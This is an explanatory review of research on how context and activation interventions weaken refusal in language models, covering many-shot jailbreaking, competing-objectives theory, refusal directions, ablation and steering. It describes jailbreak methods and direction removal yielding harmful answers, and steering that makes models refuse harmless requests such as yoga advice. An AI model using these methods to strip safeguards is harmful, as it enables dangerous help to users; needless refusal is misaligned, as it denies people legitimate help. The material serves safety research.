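# How context weakens refusal and self-restraint in language models, and what happens inside them

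## What refusal is and how it is studied inside a model

Refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request, in whole or in the part that matters. Companies that build chat assistants train them to refuse help with serious harm and to hold back in some other ways. The training works for most ordinary requests, but the text around a request (the context) can weaken the training's effect. A model may refuse a request that comes alone but answer it in a long conversation or a fictional frame. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation built to obtain such an answer. Some researchers study only the prompts and the model's responses. Others record and alter the numbers that the model computes while it reads.

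This report uses "self-restraint" for a wider set of trained limits that includes refusal. An assistant that declines a pupil's request for a cruel poem about a classmate is refusing. If someone asks whether it gets lonely between conversations and it replies that nobody knows whether AI systems have emotions, it has answered rather than refused, but it has held back from a claim about itself that a fictional robot might readily make. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists several ways developers can set this second kind of limit: training an assistant to deny having emotions, giving it a stock statement of uncertainty, and interfering as little as possible. A context that loosens one limit need not loosen another. For example, an assistant that someone has talked into describing its childhood will not necessarily give dangerous help.

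### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computation, until it predicts a very large body of text well. The result is a base model, which has not been trained to answer users. To find out what sort of speaker base models take on, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gave them openings such as "My job is to" to complete, because they had not yet learned to take turns in a chat.

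Context alone can make a base model act roughly like an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. Post-training makes this effect last. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust its weights so that replies they rate as helpful become more probable and replies they rate as harmful become less probable. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that, in several families of openly available models, the preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or near zero in base models and emerges through post-training.

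Post-training also teaches the model a layout called the chat template. Software puts marker tokens around the user's message and adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes its reply after that marker. The developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies all reach the model as one sequence of tokens.

A model with fixed weights can behave differently in different contexts because its reply depends on the input sequence as well as the weights. Post-training makes refusal more likely on inputs like those in the training dialogues, but leaves in place much of what the model had learned about how other speakers talk. Marks and colleagues describe pre-training as producing a model that can simulate many personas, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. On this account, cues in a conversation can make another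 persona more likely, which is one way to understand persona drift, where a model moves away from its default character as a conversation goes on.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) express a similar idea in terms of probability in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The probability that a model gives a particular reply depends on how much weight it gives to each of several hidden concepts, such as personas. Every example in the context adds evidence for some concepts and against others.

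The persona account does not easily explain why strings of near-gibberish, found by optimisation, can make a model comply with harmful requests. It is hard to see why such a string should suggest a more compliant character. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to faults in the underlying model that distort its portrayal of the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete their account is. Nguyen's results also complicate the persona account, because the trained preference for harmless tasks shaped what models predicted the *user* would write, so post-training had changed more than how the model writes the Assistant.

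### Layers, the residual stream and directions

Between input and output a model has a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters as a list of numbers, a vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its values at a given point the activations. In a standard model a layer makes two additions. Its attention component brings in information from other tokens; its multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately:

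stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed and change the sum at a chosen place.

The assistant-start tokens are an especially useful place to study refusal. They are the few template tokens between the end of the user's message and the first word of the reply, so the model has processed the whole request but has not yet generated any of its reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) concentrated their analysis there for that reason in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

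A vector with two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A residual-stream vector has thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same, and a direction in activation space is the way such an arrow points. Much of the research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent a concept as a direction and that the distance along it measures how strongly the concept is present. According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), there is good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that this is true of some concepts, but several studies have shown that the strong version, that it is true of all concepts, is false for some models. The same review describes the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that splits activations into many learned components without anyone naming the concepts in advance. The components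 it finds depend on the text it is trained on. Autoencoders trained on chat-formatted data had a good component for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on pre-training data generally did not.

### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Take *n* texts that have some property and *m* texts that lack it, record the activation *a* for each at the same place in the model, and compute

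r = (1/n) Σ a(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ a(yⱼ)

where the *x* are the texts with the property and the *y* those without. The method goes by the name of difference in means. An invented example with two-number activations shows all the steps. Let the property be formal language.

Two formal messages give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6). Two casual messages give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the casual mean from the formal mean gives r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the same direction with length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

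A researcher can now do three things with this direction.

To measure how formal a new message with activation (5, 5) is, we multiply each number by the matching number in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and add the results: 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The formal messages score 6.4 and 9.2 and the casual ones 3.0 and 2.6, so the new message looks formal. A classifier that reads activations in this way is called a probe.

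Activation steering adds the direction r to an activation while the model runs. For the casual message at (1, 3), this moves the activation to (4, 7) and raises its score from 3 to 8. If the reply turns formal, the direction affects behaviour.

Ablation removes a message's component along the direction. For the message at (5, 5), that component is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Ablation shows which behaviour depends on the direction.

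Arditi and colleagues studied refusal by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, and found such a direction in 13 open chat models. The choice of groups matters because subtraction keeps every average difference between them. If the formal messages in the example were also longer, r would partly be a direction for length. Harmful and harmless requests differ in subject and vocabulary, in whether the model detects harm, and in whether it is about to refuse, and the formula doesn't separate these differences.

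### What reading and intervening can prove

If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the two are correlated. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. The probe's success shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the probe's prediction and the reply.

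A probe may rely on parts of the activation that don't affect the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measures the causal effect of a direction by copying its value from one input into another and recording how much the output changes. Some directions that probes weight heavily have no effect on this test.

A direction can separate true from false statements in a model's activations yet have little influence on the model's judgments. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tested directions that separated true from false statements about cities by shifting activations along them while Llama 2 models judged statements about Spanish words. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treats a false statement as it would a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe, scored 0.13, while the difference-in-means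 direction scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.55 and 0.58. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also reports larger causal effects for difference-in-means directions than for two other kinds of probe, with more erratic results in early layers. The popularity of difference-in-means therefore has an empirical basis, though the size of its advantage depends on the model.

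Adding or removing a direction gives causal evidence, because the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. According to Joshi and colleagues, this evidence supports the claim that intervening at that place in the model changes refusal under the test conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. An average effect over many prompts also does not establish what would have happened on one particular prompt. Barez and colleagues make the related point that a direction that steers refusal need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

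Another difficulty is that an intervention can put the model into an unnatural state. In the invented example, removing the direction gave the message a score of 0, although no message, formal or casual, had scored below 2.6. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is common. They compared natural and altered activations for three popular techniques, including patching with mean differences, and the altered activations departed from the natural range in every case. This is often harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. But they showed in small constructed networks that an unnatural state can also activate pathways that are normally inactive, and that these can produce exactly the behaviour the researcher predicted. The experiment then appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the model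 normally works, when it has only found another way to produce the same output.

Checking for unusual activity detects only some of the interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers planted hidden pathways in language models so they would know when this had happened. Their warning statistic detected 80 to 94 per cent of these cases when the pathway left traces in individual neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent when activity stayed within its normal range.

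### How researchers score refusal

All these experiments must count refusals, and the simplest method is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues did this, but because phrase-matching does not show whether a reply is coherent or harmful, they also used a separate classifier to score each reply for safety. Phrase-matching also depends on arbitrary details. *INSEP* (2026) searches for 23 phrases in the first 150 characters. A screen in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) searches for 20 patterns in the first 1,500 characters, uses a second list for procedural content, and counts an empty reply as a non-refusal. That paper warns that its screen "does not establish harmful compliance".

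Most recent studies therefore have another language model judge what the reply delivers. The two methods can disagree about the same text:

| Reply to a harmful request | Phrase-matching | Judgement by content |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises, then gives the help | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Turns to a safe alternative without a stock phrase | Not a refusal | Refusal |
| Repeats one phrase over and over | Not a refusal | Neither |

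The case in the first row occurs in practice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. They scored what each model did rather than what it said it was doing, because the two often differed. They counted full compliance in 17 per cent of cases and partial compliance in 4 per cent. Their judge model agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 test replies.

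Studies define partial compliance differently. Li and colleagues call a reply partly compliant when it delivers a recognisable portion of what the user asked for. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses the term for replies that give general information with nothing to act on, and treats them as a type of refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts partial compliance as compliance. In that study, the judge declined to score 34 of 800 replies, so a person labelled them.

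Scoring refusals raises another problem when models use tools over many steps. The scorer in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) counts a whole run as refused if any message is a refusal, so an agent that carries out several steps and then declines the next would count as having refused.

A model that does not refuse has thus not necessarily given harmful help. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) labels repetitive and uncertain replies separately, and its rates of refusal and harmful compliance need not add up to one. A jailbreak might, for example, lower refusals from 95 to 40 in 100 requests. If 35 of the other 60 replies contain usable help and 25 are evasive or broken, counting all 60 as harmful overstates the number of harmful replies by about 70%. Interventions on activations make this error especially likely,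 since they can damage a model's fluency along with its restraint. For this reason, *INSEP* scores coherence and directness separately from refusal, and uses a different classifier for harm.

### Four senses of "stable"

When a context or an intervention changes a score, the change can be stable in four senses, and a study usually tests only one or two of them. Each test needs a baseline, which is the model's behaviour on the same question without the context under test.

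*Persistence* means the shift continues in later turns. *Reversibility* means behaviour returns to the baseline after a correction, a reset or removal of the context. *Transfer* means a shift of the same size appears with other wordings, tasks or software settings. *Resistance* means the model counteracts the shift while its cause is still present.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to talk like a pirate. Thirty turns later it still does, so the shift persists. The user then asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets a plain answer, so the shift does not transfer to that task. When the user tells it to stop, its replies match those of a fresh conversation, so the shift is reversible. If it had returned to ordinary English after three turns while the instruction still applied, that could be a sign of resistance, or the instruction could simply have had less effect as the conversation grew. Distinguishing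 the two would require looking inside the model or varying the length of the conversation.

How demanding a test is depends on what caused the shift. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation without the prompt or any stored memory always starts from the baseline. Correcting the model within the same conversation is a more informative test, because the old text is still part of the input. Further training changes the weights, so the resulting shift can persist across any number of new conversations. With activation steering, the researcher can stop adding the vector at any time, but text the model wrote while steered stays in the conversation and can still influence its replies.

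## What formal theories predict about context and trained restraint

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a prominent explanation of jailbreaks, tracing failures of refusal to two features of training, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. A prompt can bring these aims into conflict, for example by making a refusal an unlikely continuation of the text so far. Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training. A model may therefore be able to read and answer a request in an unusual encoding even though its safety training contained no examples of refusing such requests.

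To test the idea, they designed attacks based on each principle and ran them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks got on-topic answers to more than 96 per cent of the harmful prompts, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' own safety testing. When they neutralised or reversed the key instructions in two of the attacks, GPT-4 stopped giving the restricted answers. This is fair evidence that the conflict caused the failure, not merely the length or oddity of the prompt. The models are now several generations old, but the argument did not depend on their size. More data and computing power do not remove the conflict between objectives, and a more capable model understands more kinds of text that safety training has to cover.

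The explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as one, and calls the reasons why safeguards fail under certain attacks "insufficiently understood". The explanation also contains no quantities, so it does not predict how much context a shift takes.

### Why rare behaviour can come back

A theorem from the same year does address the amount of context. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence a model might produce from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

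P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and w is the weight of the bad source before the model has read anything. Safety training makes w small. Once the model has read a prompt s, the odds on the bad source are

w / (1 − w) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that the bad source would be much more likely to produce therefore moves weight towards that source.

The proof assumes that the model's weights are fixed and that w is greater than zero. It also assumes that the bad source stays bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative limit. Finally, the two sources must remain distinguishable: however much text from the bad source the model has already read, one more sentence of it must on average add at least β to the logarithm of the odds. Under these conditions, a prompt of

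(1/β) × (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences exists that brings the model's average score below the limit plus ε, where ε is any small margin.

Rarity gives limited protection because the number of sentences in the formula grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. With the invented values β = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 9 sentences if the bad source starts with a weight of one in a million, and about 16 if further training makes it a million times rarer. Only a weight of exactly zero puts a model outside the theorem, and no finite number of clean test replies can show that a weight is exactly zero.

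The mixture is a mild assumption, since one can split any distribution in two, but distinguishability is a stronger one. If safety training includes many hostile conversations in which the assistant refuses, hostile text from users becomes likely under the good source too, so it separates the two sources less well. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the required prompt length may follow a different formula if the gap between the sources shrinks as the prompt grows.

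The theorem also extends to some common protections. A developer's opening instructions increase the required prompt length roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. Sampling n replies and keeping the best one adds only (log n)/β sentences. In a conversation, the model's early replies most probably come from the good source, so each refusal is evidence for that source and the user needs more text to outweigh it. This would look like resistance from outside, although the theory contains no process that detects a shift and opposes it.

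Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a substitute. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and fed the text it produced to the original chat model. The gap between the two models' predictions closed at a rate that implied a tipping length of about three sentences, close to the length at which the chat model became disagreeable. A standard opening instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. Their estimate of β was five times smaller for the base model than for the chat model, so they conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. These results fit the theory, but a model fine-tuned to be disagreeable is not a component of the original model, and a disagreeable reply is much milder than help with serious harm.

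### The power law for many examples

Many-shot prompting places a long series of example exchanges before the final question. In the jailbreak version, the examples show an assistant complying with requests that the model would normally refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that the jailbreak had no effect on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256.

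Counting harmful replies misses the early part of such a change. A probability that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand still produces almost no harmful replies in an ordinary test. They therefore also measured the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply, which falls towards zero as that reply becomes certain. Its average followed a power law in the number of examples n:

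average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly examples take effect, and K sets a floor. With the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, every fourfold increase in examples halves the quantity. It is 8 after one example, 4 after four, 2 after 16 and 1 after 64. These values correspond to probabilities of about 0.03, 1.8, 14 and 37 per cent.

Safety training raised the starting level but did not reduce the exponent. Training the model to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples had much the same result. In the invented case, if training doubled C, a user would need four times as many examples to reach the same probability. Needing more examples is an obstacle if the developer limits the length of the input, but otherwise it only delays the user.

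Power laws also described how models learned six harmless question-answering and reasoning tasks from examples. Anil and colleagues infer that many-shot jailbreaks probably use the same in-context learning that makes models useful, so they would be hard to block without making models worse at other tasks. Examples about discrimination alone did not lead the model to comply with requests for deception, but examples on varied topics did, even though none involved deception.

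### Context as evidence, steering as a prior

The belief model of Bigelow and colleagues combines this power law with activation steering in one equation. It considers a concept c, such as a persona, and its complement c′, which covers every other way of behaving. The model's "belief" in c is the probability weight on c, and implies nothing about conscious opinion. Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of c after the context = log prior odds + log [ p(context | c) / p(context | c′) ]

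The prior odds describe the default before any examples, and the last term is the evidence from the context. Each example that contradicts a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. In the experiments, every example matched c and contradicted c′, so the evidence for c would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N.

Real models learn more slowly than that, so the equation discounts later examples. If the nth example contributes A × n^(−α), as the power law suggests, the first N examples together contribute approximately γ × N^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α). Bigelow and colleagues took the form of this discount, which Bayes' rule does not imply, from earlier measurements and fitted its size to their data.

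Steering enters through the linear representation hypothesis. If the log-odds of c rise in a straight line along a direction in activation space, adding that direction with strength m raises them by a constant a times m. The increase is the same for every input, which is why they treat steering as a change to the prior. The full model is

log-odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds without steering. Converting log-odds to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), produces the S-shaped curve. When the log-odds are far below zero, the probability is close to zero and further evidence barely changes it. Around zero, where the probability is one half, the same amount of evidence changes it a great deal. Far above zero, the probability is already close to one and has little room to rise. The tipping point is the number of examples at which the log-odds reach zero:

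N* = [ −(b + a·m) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

An invented example shows how the terms combine. Let the prior log-odds be −6 and the evidence 1.5 × √N. Without steering the tipping point is where 1.5 × √N = 6, so √N = 4 and N = 16. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds leaves only 3 for the examples to supply, so √N = 2 and N = 4. Steering that subtracts 3 leaves 9, so √N = 6 and N = 36. The probabilities of behaving like the persona are:

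| Examples | Steering −3 | No steering | Steering +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 36 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

The top row matters for safety tests because a test with 100 prompts and no examples would probably find no failures in either the unsteered model or the one steered by −3, even though one tips after 16 examples and the other after 36. The same applies to training that lowers the prior. Two models can have indistinguishable refusal rates on single requests and still differ widely in how much context they withstand.

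Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with up to 128 examples. Five datasets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each contained 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement, and the researchers recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". At steering strengths not used to fit the equation, predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. Predictions of the tipping point were somewhat less accurate for Qwen, with a correlation of 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B also had a correlation of 0.98, but it needed only a few examples to take on a persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express.

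These are good fits for an equation with four adjustable numbers, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data came from the same datasets at other steering strengths, and the equation describes average behaviour, not single replies. It also holds only for moderate steering, because very strong steering pushed answers towards chance.

A larger limitation is that the questions involved no refusal. Answering "Yes" to an unpleasant statement takes one word, while a reply to a harmful request is longer and may comply only in part. High accuracy on persona statements therefore does not show that the equation predicts jailbreaks, let alone that the effects of steering refusal and adding examples simply add together.

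There is more evidence for the context half of the theory. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a related Bayesian formula to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included harmful requests. The formula's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.164 and 0.168 for two kinds of power law. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The data are compatible with Bayesian learning, but since other curves fit equally well, Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

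They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still raised the weight on those behaviours to near its maximum. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training changes the starting level more than the exponent. The pattern may not hold for all training, however. In small models trained on artificial data, light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, while heavier fine-tuning also weakened what the model had learned about the disfavoured tasks. Larger models needed more fine-tuning for the same effect.

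### What the theories imply for persistence and reversal

None of these theories has a term for the passage of time. In all of them, a shift persists because its cause is still in the input. They differ on what happens when new text follows the old text.

Under competing objectives, an instruction that conflicts with safety should weaken refusal only while it remains in force, and withdrawing it should restore refusal. Wei and colleagues add that once a reply has begun to comply, pre-training makes the model more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly, so a shift should be especially hard to undo in the middle of an answer. Under mismatched generalisation, if a user gets an answer in an unusual encoding and then repeats the request in plain language, the model should refuse, because safety training covers plain language. Continued compliance would suggest that mismatched generalisation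 is not the full explanation and that the model was treating its earlier answers as evidence of how to respond.

The odds formula of Wolf and colleagues also predicts that text the good source is more likely to produce should move a model back toward good behaviour, and that a longer harmful prompt should need a longer correction. Their bound is harder to refute, because it implies only that *some* prompt succeeds, so one failed prompt is not evidence against it. A better test would feed a model increasingly long text from a close approximation of its bad source. If the probability of bad behaviour levelled off well below one, the assumption of distinguishability would probably be false for that model. Such a plateau would appear as a large K in the power law, and Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K during safety training.

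The Bayesian belief model predicts how many contrary examples it takes to undo a persona, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test this prediction because all their examples supported the persona. If n examples support the persona and k contradict it, their likelihood rule gives evidence of γ × (n − k) / (n + k)^α. With the invented numbers used earlier, 36 supporting examples put the persona's probability at 95 per cent. About 10 contrary examples then bring it just below one half, but a full return to the baseline takes 36. Behaviour would thus appear to recover long before the underlying log-odds did. The rule also ignores the order of the examples, so the 36 contrary examples should have the same effect whether they come before or after the supporting ones, and a large effect of order would count against the rule.

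The assumption that all pieces of context count equally already looks doubtful. In one test by Anil and colleagues with 205 harmful examples, adding demonstrations of refusal at the start reduced the attack's success rate only from 61 to 54 per cent, while plain-language warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2 per cent. A few sentences can evidently outweigh many examples, so a useful theory of reversal has to account for how informative a piece of text is as well as its length. However, the warnings were part of the original prompt, and a correction given after the model has complied may be weaker.

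The evidence account also applies equally to deliberate attacks and accidental influence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift as the change from p(y | x, ∅), the probability of reply y to question x with no prior context, to p(y | x, c), its probability after context c. This covers both deliberate persuasion and material a model merely reads during a task. If belief depends only on evidence, equally informative text should produce equal shifts in both cases, and text that favours neither concept should produce none.

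Results with long inputs conflict with that last prediction. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested tool-using agents after adding padding to their context. Refusal rates shifted unpredictably with the padding's length, type and position, and some models refused more often with certain amounts of it. A pure evidence account can explain this only if the padding happened to resemble one persona more than another. The agents also became much worse at their tasks by about 100,000 tokens, so some of the change in refusals may reflect a general loss of competence.

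The belief model can also be tested on text that the language model writes itself. If a strictly Bayesian learner generates the next items in a sequence and then reads them as data, its prediction may move either way in a single run, but the average over many runs should stay the same. This is called the martingale property. In a conversation where the user adds nothing informative, some runs would settle into the persona and others into the default, with no overall drift. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested language models on data whose order carried no information and found that they satisfied this property over short runs but drifted over longer ones. A shift in a long conversation could therefore grow or fade without any new evidence, and the belief model cannot predict which.

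The equation separates the steering vector's direct effect, the term a·m, from the influence of text the model wrote while steered. In the invented example, a model with 4 examples and steering of +3 is at its tipping point of 50 per cent, and removing the vector alone returns it to 4.7 per cent. If the model first writes 12 replies in the persona, and those count as examples, it has 16 in its context and stays at 50 per cent without steering. A researcher could check this by deleting the 12 replies when the steering stops. If the persona stayed just as strong, something other than the replies would be sustaining it.

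## What changing activations shows about how refusal is represented

A prompt can affect refusal only through the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction in activation space controls whether a chat model refuses. Later studies confirmed that one direction can control many refusals, but they also found other directions that can do the same, and kinds of refusal that no single direction reliably controls.

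### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute difference-in-means directions at several places in each model. For each model, they kept the direction that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions while changing other behaviour least.

Researchers tested whether refusal depends on this direction by removing it while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. The researchers also tested whether the direction is enough to cause refusal by adding it while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of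 yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Refusal may still depend on other directions too, just as a doorbell needs a button and a wire as well as a battery. Harmful requests may also normally cause refusal in another way, just as visitors normally ring a doorbell by pressing the button, even though touching two wires together would also ring it.

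Whether refusal needs the direction also depends on context. On a different set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 80 per cent when the requests came alone, but to only 23 per cent when they followed the developer's default instructions, which contain explicit safety guidelines. The two larger Llama-2 models showed the same pattern, while the default instructions made little difference to the Qwen models. So in some models, safety instructions can sustain refusal without the direction. Further tests suggested that the wording of the instructions did not fully explain the difference between the model families, which may respond differently to developer instructions in general.

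### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They optimised each direction so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it would stop the model from refusing harmful requests and leave its replies to harmless ones unchanged.

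The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions, or better, and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered its score to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference-in-means direction evidently captured something besides refusal.

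They then searched for whole regions of directions, called concept cones. A concept cone contains every direction made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basis directions, which in this study were at right angles to one another. In two dimensions, the basis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a cone containing every arrow that points right, up or anywhere in between, such as (0.6, 0.8). If it is a refusal cone, adding any direction in it to the model's activations makes refusal more likely, and removing that direction makes refusal less likely.

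Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by randomly sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones.

A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that several directions can influence. Two directions at right angles can affect each other because later layers can mix them. Suppose a harmful request gives the activation (4, 1), and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, producing (4, 3). If a researcher removes the first direction, the activation becomes (0, 1), the layer adds nothing, and the second number stays at 1. Removing the first direction has therefore weakened the second. Wollschläger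 and colleagues observed this effect in real models.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one does not change the strength of the other in the activations at any layer. Several refusal directions passed. Each reduced refusal more than a random direction did, though those found later in the search had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together reduced refusal more than removing one, which would be surprising if they were all the same mechanism. Input text could also weaken at least one of these directions, and strings that the researchers optimised to do this got harmful answers in 36 per cent of cases.

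A threshold would explain why removing any one of several independent directions stops refusal. Suppose a model refuses when a total score reaches 5, and two directions each contribute 3 on a harmful request. Removing either leaves 3, so the model complies, and each direction looks necessary when tested alone.

It remains uncertain how different the mechanisms are. Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target replies in every search, and they had produced those replies by intervening on the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

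### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned crime or hate speech. Others concerned abilities the model lacks, questions that treat it as a person, questions too incomplete to answer, or harmless requests that look dangerous.

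Each kind of refusal had its own difference-in-means direction. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities or information.

Steering along these different directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The test set contained 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92 per cent of both groups, so it did not make the model better at telling which requests to refuse. The reasons the model gave did depend on the direction. Steering along the direction for questions that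 treat the model as a person made it refuse on the grounds that it isn't human, while the safety directions made it cite harm or illegality.

Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because the results can't differ much when steering makes a model refuse almost everything. At moderate strengths the results followed similar curves, but the safety directions took effect sooner. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B, which left both refusal rates near their starting value of 50 per cent.

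Removing directions revealed larger differences. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused up to about half of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. In Gemma, removing a direction estimated from a single kind of refusal reversed at most 14 per cent of refusals in a mixed set, whereas removing one estimated from all 11 kinds reversed 81 per cent. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a small core of components active in many kinds of refusal and many others specific to a subject or style. They explain the results by proposing that each direction combines these components differently.

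In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of refusal with closer controls. They built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. One prompt was about something fictional or unknowable, another was a request for something unsafe or private, and each had a control, differing by a small edit, that a model should answer normally. For example, all four might be requests for a telephone number, each for a different person or organisation. The final sets contained only prompts that all six test models refused or answered as intended.

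The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also report that each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them, but this adds no evidence because it follows from the cosine similarity. Even two directions at right angles would each have a projection of 0.71.

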